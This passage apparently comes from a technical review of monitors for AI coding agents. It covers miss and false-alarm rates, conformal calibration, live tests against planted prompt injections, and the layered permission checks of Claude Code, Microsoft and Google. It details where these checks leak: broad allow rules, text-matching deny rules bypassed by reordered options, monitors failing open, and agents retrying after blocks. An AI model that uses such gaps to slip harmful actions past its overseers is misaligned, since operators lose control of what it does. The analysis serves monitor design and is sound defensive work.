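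The correction does not help with a perfect score, because every result equals the average and every term in the sum is zero. The formula that Kohli used for panels of judges gives a rough alternative. Ten runs whose results have correlation *r* are worth 10/(1 + 9*r*) independent runs:

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | Success rate that the test rules out |
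|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | Above 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | Above 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | Above 4.1% |

Because no attack succeeded, the results provide no estimate of *r*, so the limit could be anywhere in this range. Also, the attacks targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the newer models might succeed more often.

The test is even less informative about the monitor itself, because the agents resisted almost every attack without it. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The results for OpenAI's Codex show more about monitoring because its agent was easier to mislead. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 137 times in 720 with full access and 42 times with the monitor on. OpenAI has since updated that monitor.

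### Small errors over long work

A miss rate that looks low for one action can still produce a high risk over thousands. Suppose each action has a chance *q* of being harmful, the monitor misses a share *b* of harmful actions, and the agent takes *H* actions. The chance that a particular action is both harmful and missed is *qb*. If the actions are independent, Ray gives the chance that at least one harmful action gets through as

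1 − (1 − *qb*)ᴴ.

The table uses one harmful action in 10,000, the base rate from the example about human review:

| Actions | Chance of at least one miss, *b* = 17% | Chance of at least one miss, *b* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 10% |

Because the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, the 16% in the third row could be as low as 9% or as high as 26%.

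Real actions are not independent, since a confused agent may repeat one mistake many times in a session. For a given average number of misses, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one miss but raises the chance of several together. The average, *H* × *q* × *b*, is the same whether or not actions are independent. It is also an upper limit on the chance of at least one miss, which in the third row is 17%.

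An operator can work backwards from an acceptable risk. To keep the chance of a miss in 10,000 actions to 1%, the miss rate has to be about 1%, and showing this takes about 300 harmful test cases with no misses. If the agent proposes harmful actions ten times as often, the miss rate has to be 0.1% and the test needs 3,000 cases. The estimate of *q*, the rate at which the agent proposes harmful actions, is often the weakest part of this calculation, because it depends on the agent and the work, and the operator may have seen few harmful actions or none.

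### A threshold with a guarantee

An operator can choose a miss rate and calculate the threshold from it, rather than choosing a threshold and then measuring the miss rate. Ray does this with *conformal calibration*, which makes no assumption about how the monitor's scores are distributed. The operator collects *n* actions known to be harmful and has the monitor score them. For a target miss rate *δ*, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1) × *δ* rounded down.

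With 99 harmful actions and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, and the monitor blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 99. If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%, however good or bad the monitor is.

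That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 actions the operator might have collected. An unlucky set produces a threshold that is too high, and in this example the true miss rate could exceed 8% about one time in ten.

To cover a whole task of *H* actions, Ray divides the target by *H*, in case every action is harmful. He checked this in a simulation of 20-action tasks in which all the assumptions held. With targets of 1%, 5% and 20%, a harmful action got through in 0.98%, 4.9% and 18.2% of tasks. The method met its targets without being much stricter than necessary.

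The method's drawback is that it needs many harmful examples. If (*n* + 1) × *δ* is less than one, no score in the set is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the monitor can meet the target only by blocking everything. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples for a single action, 399 for a 20-action task and almost 200,000 for a 10,000-action task. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by *H*, but requires recorded tasks that resemble future ones.

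Ray ran into this limit when he calibrated 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo. He repeatedly split 35 harmful instructions into two halves, one to set the threshold and one to check it, which left only 17 or 18 for calibration. At the 5% target, every judge had to block everything.

Looser targets gave usable thresholds, but the evidence that those thresholds met the target was not always convincing. With a maximum miss rate of 20% as the target, Gemma 2 9B missed 13.8% of the harmful instructions, but the upper end of the margin of error was 26%. Four targets and 23 judges gave 92 combinations. In 24 of them the judge blocked everything, and in 26 it met the target even after Ray allowed for uncertainty. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the target but the margin of error extended beyond it.

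The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, which depend on how well the judge separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Ray calibrated several judges to a 10% target for misses on a separate set of 60 tool calls. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, blocked all the harmless calls. A judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of them, and one with 7 billion blocked 3%. All three met the target on average, but only the 7-billion-parameter judge would be practical.

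The guarantee from calibration depends on the assumption, known as *exchangeability*, that future harmful actions resemble those in the calibration set. A new version of the agent or a new kind of task can make this assumption false. Nobody can calibrate a monitor on a kind of harm that has never been recorded. Ordinary calibration also loses its guarantee if someone adapts to the monitor, because later harmful actions will no longer resemble the earlier ones.

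### When blocking changes what happens next

*Offline* scores, which are computed from recorded actions, don't measure how the agent reacts to a block. Anthropic reports that in auto mode the agent usually finds an acceptable alternative after a block, and in those cases one correct block is enough. But if an agent proposed three variants of a harmful action, a monitor with a 17% miss rate would have a 43% chance of allowing at least one, assuming independent errors.

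Recordings made without a monitor cannot show which of these will happen. Ray proved this with the pair of systems described earlier, which behave identically until something blocks them. However much of their unmonitored behaviour is recorded, nobody can work out from it how many harmless actions a monitor would have to block to prevent all harm.

He also calculated an example in which the agent's reaction to a block affects how the monitor should work. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent makes one more proposal, which is harmful 60% of the time if the first one had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low score. The second proposal gets the same score either way, so the monitor can distinguish the two cases only if it has stored the first score. To keep the risk per task to 5%, a monitor that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task,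 while one that uses the same judge with a fixed threshold has to block 1.14.

Ray therefore tested monitors on a working agent. The agent, a small model named Qwen 2.5 7B, attempted AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. Each condition had 949 runs, or *episodes*. In one condition, a judge with 3 billion parameters scored each tool call and blocked any call that scored 0.5 or more.

| Type of task | Runs | Successful attacks, without → with monitor | Tasks completed, without → with monitor | Calls blocked |
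|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 → 0 | 38.2% → 37.5% | 91% |
| Team messaging | 105 | 25 → 3 | 21.9% → 16.2% | 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 → 1 | 10.7% → 6.4% | 62% |
| Office work | 560 | 0 → 0 | 26.4% → 16.3% | 85% |
| All | 949 | 45 → 4 | 25.4% → 18.0% | 78% |

The monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. Task completion fell most in office work, where no attack succeeded even without the monitor. The share of calls blocked is a poor guide to the work lost. In banking, the monitor blocked 91% of calls, but the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without the monitor.

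A more lenient monitor, with a larger judge and a threshold of 0.7, blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%. Successful attacks fell to 30, a drop that could be due to chance. The two monitors differed in both judge and threshold, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

In the offline test, no other judge significantly beat Gemma 2 9B. When Ray tried it with a working agent on the banking and messaging tasks, it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. At the strictest threshold in banking, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and task success fell from 41% to 33%. The agent's reactions may not be the only reason the offline and live results differed, since the offline test used bare instructions and the live one used tool calls.

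These live results are uncertain too. The 949 runs combine 97 user tasks with 35 planted goals, so they are clustered like the 720 attempts on Claude Code. Results also vary when the experiment is repeated. In the rerun of 389 tasks described earlier, which left out office work, Ray counted 38 successful attacks without the monitor and 9 with the strict one. The strict monitor's benefit is large enough to remain despite this variation, but a more capable agent might react differently to being blocked.

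### What a report on a monitor should contain

Whether a measured rate is good enough depends partly on what people would do without the monitor. Anthropic describes auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action themselves.

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on monitors, so that operators can make such comparisons. A report should state:

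- the language in which people write the policy, the outside answers that its rules rely on, and the data that the monitor treats as trustworthy
- the target miss rate and false-alarm rate, as well as any overall score such as the AUC
- whether the agent can see that the monitor has blocked an action, with runs of the same tasks with and without the monitor
- for any guarantee, which cases the developers used for calibration, why future cases should resemble them, and how much allowance the guarantee makes for someone adapting to the monitor.

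A target might be a miss rate of at most 5% with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Developers cannot tell from the AUC whether a monitor meets this target, because the AUC is not tied to a particular threshold. Three of the judges in Ray's test had AUCs of about 0.81 but clearly different miss rates at the low false-alarm rates an operator would want. Ray also asks developers to disclose when a monitor meets its target only by blocking everything.

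The test cases matter as much as the threshold. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, missed 15% of the harmful actions in Ray's set of 60 tool calls and 46% of the harmful instructions from AgentDojo, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% on both. An operator who saw only the result on Ray's set would greatly underestimate the miss rate on AgentDojo.

Tether and auto mode each meet part of this standard. Sistla and colleagues set out their policy and give both error rates, but their main comparison used recorded work. Anthropic has published both error rates for auto mode, but measured each on a different set of actions. Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios with and without the monitor, but too few attacks succeeded without it to show how much it helped.

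## How are deterministic checks, LLM-based monitors and people combined?

Most working systems use more than one kind of monitor. How often harm gets past all of them depends on the order in which they act, which ones can overrule the others, and how much their mistakes overlap.

### The order of decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes how auto mode handled an action in November 2026. The first step that applies settles the matter:

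1. Software compares the action with rules that the user or an administrator has written. An allow rule lets the action run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule sends it to the user.
2. File reads and edits inside the project folder run without review. Changes to certain protected files, such as the agent's own settings, do not get this exemption.
3. The classifier judges almost everything else.
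4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and carries on. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

Another model screens what the agent reads. When a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, this model adds a warning before the agent sees the text. Anthropic notes that, to succeed, a planted instruction then has to get past the screening, mislead the agent, and produce an action that the classifier accepts without having read the instruction.

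The user comes in late in this sequence. A harmful action that the classifier allows runs at once, so the fallback to a person cannot catch it. The fallback lets harmless work continue after the classifier wrongly blocks it, and it interrupts an agent that keeps proposing things it should not do. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three harmless actions. When harmless work does trigger the fallback, the errors therefore probably have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the classifier usually lacks some fact about the user's systems, such as that a certain storage server belongs to the company.

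A user who wants to see particular actions before they run can write an ask rule for them, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

In March 2026, Anthropic ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, since nobody was there to ask. By November it had changed this so that the agent keeps working after an action is blocked. A long overnight job can now continue despite a series of false alarms, but an agent attempting a harmful action can also keep trying. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, it would let through at least one of ten 84% of the time. Repeated proposals tend to resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower.

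### Permissions that are too broad

A deny rule adds an objection to whatever the classifier might decide, whereas an allow rule removes the classifier's review altogether. If a share *s* of harmful actions matches an allow rule, and the classifier misses a share *b* of the others, then

overall miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Many users have a rule that approves any command starting with "python", which means it approves almost anything. If half of all harmful actions ran through Python, the rule would approve that half, and a classifier that missed 17% of the rest would bring the overall miss rate to 58.5%.

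For this reason, auto mode suspends rules that approve all shell commands, any use of a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, or package managers' "run" commands. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

Narrow rules, such as one that approves a project's test command, stay in force, but even these can let through a harmful option or file name that the rule's author did not think of. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for a verdict.

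### What hard denies add

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading what the user had consented to. By August 2026, the company had introduced *hard denies*, which are rules that no consent can override. The built-in rule forbids sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Claude Code has several ways of forbidding an action, and they differ in who applies them and what can override them:

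| Form of the prohibition | What applies it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| A remark in conversation, such as "don't push" | The classifier | A later message from the user; it can also drop out when the system shortens a long conversation |
| Soft deny | The classifier | A specific request from the user, or a written exception |
| Hard deny | The classifier | Nothing, if the classifier recognises the action |
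| Deny rule set by an administrator | Ordinary software, before the classifier | Nothing, if the command matches the rule |

A hard deny is a rule in ordinary language that the classifier reads and applies, so it still depends on a model's judgement. To apply a rule against sending secrets to outsiders, the classifier has to recognise that an upload would do so. If it mistakes an outsider's address for one of the company's own, it will allow the upload. Making a rule unconditional can prevent misses caused by misreading consent, but not those caused by failing to recognise the action.

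Anthropic recommends deny rules to anyone who needs a hard guarantee, but these rules can miss equivalent commands because the software matches text. In the documentation's example, a rule for commands that begin with "git push" does not match if an option comes between the two words. A language model would easily recognize that the two commands do the same thing. An administrator can therefore write an important rule both as a deny rule and as an instruction to the classifier. The software then blocks every command that matches, and the classifier may catch the rest.

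### Keeping models out of the decision

By contrast, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, free software for controlling what agents do, uses only written rules to allow or deny actions. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a short record of this design decision dated 26 March, rules out using any language model in that step.

The sources give three main reasons for using rules. Rules take less than a millisecond, while guards based on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Rules also give the same result each time, which makes them easier to test and audit, and they keep working when a model is unavailable. Microsoft says decisions must not depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability".

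The drawback is that nothing in the enforcement step can interpret open text. Microsoft moves that work to other steps, for example to people who draft the rules or review the results of trial runs. This suits a rule such as "no refunds above £200 without approval". But the enforcement step couldn't check whether an outgoing email breaks the email assistant's privacy rule, so the designer would have to use a cruder rule, such as allowing emails only to people on the approved list.

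*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) argues for using both deterministic checks and LLM-based monitors. It describes a layer of deterministic "policy engines" outside the model. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. In another, it stops the agent from sending email outside the organisation just after the agent has read data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

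The layer above this relies on models. It includes small models trained to spot attacks, and models that predict whether a plan will end badly and can then trigger stricter rules. It also includes training the agent to ignore planted instructions, which makes misbehaviour less likely but is not a form of monitoring. Díaz and colleagues think neither layer is enough, because rules cannot tell a user who wants a document summarised and emailed from an attacker who wants it leaked, and models can fail unpredictably.

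People have a different role here than in Claude Code's auto mode. In Google's example, the system involves the user because a purchase is large, whether or not any model flags it as suspicious. This protects against a confident mistake by the model, and the user gets few requests if large purchases are rare. The paper is weaker evidence of what Google has built, since Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework" in their abstract.

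### Blocking when either monitor objects

Suppose that an action goes ahead only if two monitors both allow it. With *b*₁ and *b*₂ for their miss rates and *a*₁ and *a*₂ for their false-alarm rates,

max(0, *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*b*₁, *b*₂)

max(*a*₁, *a*₂) ≤ joint false-alarm rate ≤ min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂).

A harmful action gets through only if both monitors miss it, so the pair misses no more than the better monitor does alone. If the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, both monitors must miss some of the same harmful actions. Otherwise, the pair may catch every harmful action. The pair also blocks every harmless action that either monitor blocks, so it raises at least as many false alarms as whichever monitor raises more on its own.

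Within these limits, everything depends on the overlap. If *r* is the correlation between the two monitors' misses on harmful actions,

joint miss rate = *b*₁*b*₂ + *r* × √(*b*₁(1 − *b*₁)*b*₂(1 − *b*₂)).

For monitors with miss rates of 17% and 10%, this gives:

| Overlap between the misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 1.7% |
| *r* = 0.39, the average among the nine models in Kohli's panel | 6.1% |
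| Complete | 10% |

An operator who assumed the monitors were independent would expect 17 misses in every thousand harmful actions, but could see a hundred. Kohli's figure comes from a different task, so it is only an indication of how far real monitors might fall short of independence.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode and the testers both missed 10.4% of cases, compared with the 9.5% expected if their errors were independent. The measured rate was close to the maximum possible, which was auto mode's own miss rate of 11%.

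Rules and language models seem more likely to make different mistakes, but correlation is an awkward way to describe a rule, because a good rule catches everything within its range and nothing outside it. Suppose an operator's rules cover 70% of harmful actions, and a model misses 17% of all harmful actions. If the model misses the same share of harmful actions inside and outside the rules' range, the two together miss 5.1%. If all the model's misses fall outside that range, the two together miss 17%, and the rules only add certainty about actions the model would have caught anyway.

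In the comparison between Tether and auto mode, Tether caught every harmful trajectory, so adding auto mode could not have stopped any more. It would have raised the share of harmless trajectories interrupted from 4.7% to between 9.7% and 14.4%. If auto mode's instructions had included Tether's policy, the share would have been between 4.7% and 8.1%. The reason to run both is harm that depends on meaning, which the test did not include.

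A system can also block an action only when both monitors flag it. For the same two monitors, the miss rate would then be between 17% and 27%, and the false alarm rate could not exceed that of the monitor with fewer false alarms. The two stages inside Claude Code's classifier work this way.

### When a check fails

Monitors sometimes crash, time out or return answers that the surrounding program can't read. A system *fails open* if it then lets the action go ahead, and *fails closed* if it blocks the action.

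The airline checks of Reddy and colleagues fail open. If a check crashes, the system records the error and carries out the agent's request, so that a programming mistake in a check does not block legitimate changes. This was reasonable for an experiment on how often agents complete their tasks, but an airline that relied on the checks to prevent forbidden cancellations might prefer to block the request when a check crashes.

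When a check malfunctions, Claude Code blocks the action in some cases and continues in others. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the action does not run. But if the classifier is unavailable when a second agent reports back on delegated work, the first agent still receives the report, with a note advising it to verify the work. Operators can also add their own checks, called *hooks*, which run at set moments such as before an action. According to Anthropic, if a hook that contacts a web service fails, the action continues unless the operator has changed the setting to "block".

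To see what the choice costs, suppose the monitor fails on a share *u* of actions, harmful and harmless alike. Failing open gives

miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *b*, and false-alarm rate = (1 − *u*) × *a*.

Failing closed gives

miss rate = (1 − *u*) × *b*, and false-alarm rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *a*.

With failures on 1% of actions:

| Monitor | Misses, failing open | Misses, failing closed | False alarms, failing open | False alarms, failing closed |
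|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based, missing 17% with 0.4% false alarms | 17.8% | 16.8% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| A rule that is always right when it runs | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Letting the LLM-based monitor fail open barely increases its misses, while making it fail closed more than triples its false alarms. Letting the rule fail open removes the guarantee that was the reason for having it. The figures hold only if failures are unrelated to harm. If strange actions are both more dangerous and more likely to crash the check, failing open is worse than the table indicates.

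People can also fail to answer. When Claude Code detects that an agent in auto mode is trying to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, it shows the user a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code blocks the deletion and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

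### Delay and the labour of writing policies

The order of checks affects how long the agent has to wait. If either monitor can block an action, their order doesn't change the verdict, so it makes sense to run the faster one first and skip the other if the first blocks the action. An LLM-based monitor that takes 1.6 seconds per action adds two minutes and 40 seconds to a task with 100 actions, while rules that take a millisecond per action add a tenth of a second. Claude Code also reduces the delay by exempting most reads and project edits.

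Tether's delay comes from the standard Linux tool it uses to record system calls. Sistla and colleagues expect that faster tracing built into the operating system could replace it. Faster software would do little to reduce the work of writing the policy, which can take a long time. They note that practical SELinux policies took about five years. In their own experiments the rules stayed the same, but the labels and lists had to fit each task, and the two benchmarks contain more than 420 main tasks. An organisation whose agents do varied work would have to keep producing labels and lists long after it had finished the rules.

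The work also multiplies when an organisation uses several agent frameworks, because each has its own way of attaching a check. In June 2026 Microsoft published a specification meant to reduce this work. An organisation writes its rules once, in a file that states which rules apply at which of eight points in the agent's work. Programs written in different languages can load the same file.

Anthropic's classifier needs less preparation because its rules are written in ordinary prose. The company suggests describing systems as one would to a new engineer, starting with the code repositories and main internal services that the agent may use. Claude Code can draft these descriptions from the project's files and recent commands, and a language model can check custom rules for ambiguity.

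Rules in English are quick to write, but no tool can prove that they forbid every leak. If an administrator adds a hard deny but omits the marker that keeps the defaults, the new list replaces the built-in rule against leaking data. An individual developer can also add an exception that overrides the organisation's soft deny. Tether's proofs rule out that kind of override for required policies.

### Models that supply labels to a formal checker

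Sistla and colleagues propose that a trusted model should answer questions of meaning, such as whether a code change introduces a security flaw. The model would pass its answers to the policy engine as abstract actions, alongside "copy" and "upload". The policy could then forbid a "weaken security" action just as it forbids certain uploads.

In the email assistant, a model would label each message "personal" or "not personal", and the rule would be

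allow if the recipient is on the approved list or the label is "not personal".

A proof about this rule can establish that no message labelled "personal" goes to an unapproved recipient, but it doesn't cover messages that the model has labelled wrongly. The guarantee that no personal data reaches an unapproved recipient by email therefore depends on every label being right and on the rest of the trusted computing base working. The labelling model becomes part of that base, and is the only component in it whose reliability people can only estimate from tests.

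Those estimates carry over to the whole system. If *n* items contain personal data and the model has a chance *ε* of missing it in each, then

P(at least one wrong label) ≤ *n* × *ε*.

For 20 documents and a 1% chance of error, the limit is 20%, and with independent errors the probability is 18%.

Labelling documents requires fewer judgements from the model than checking every action. If an agent used those 20 documents in 500 actions, the model would label 20 documents instead of judging 500 actions. The model also answers a narrower question, and software works out the consequences. But a wrong label can affect many later actions. If the model labels a sensitive document Public, Tether will pass that label to every copy, and the policy will allow the agent to upload all of them.

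Microsoft's June specification already has this structure, and the company has said the next version of its toolkit will adopt it. Classifiers and LLM judges can first attach labels to the proposed action. A deterministic engine then returns a verdict based on the labels, the action's details and the session's history. The specification calls for the system to fail closed if any part of this process fails. The engine keeps no history of its own, so the program running the agent must supply an accurate record of what the agent has read and what people have approved.

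This is technically consistent with Microsoft's March decision, since a model never issues the verdict. But if the rule is "deny when the judge's label is 'harmful'", the model decides in practice, and the delay and variability that Microsoft wanted to avoid return. The designer can limit the damage from wrong labels by letting labels add restrictions but never remove them. For example, a rule could deny every email to an outside address, and also deny internal emails that the model labels confidential. A wrong label might then expose a document to colleagues, but not to anyone outside the company.
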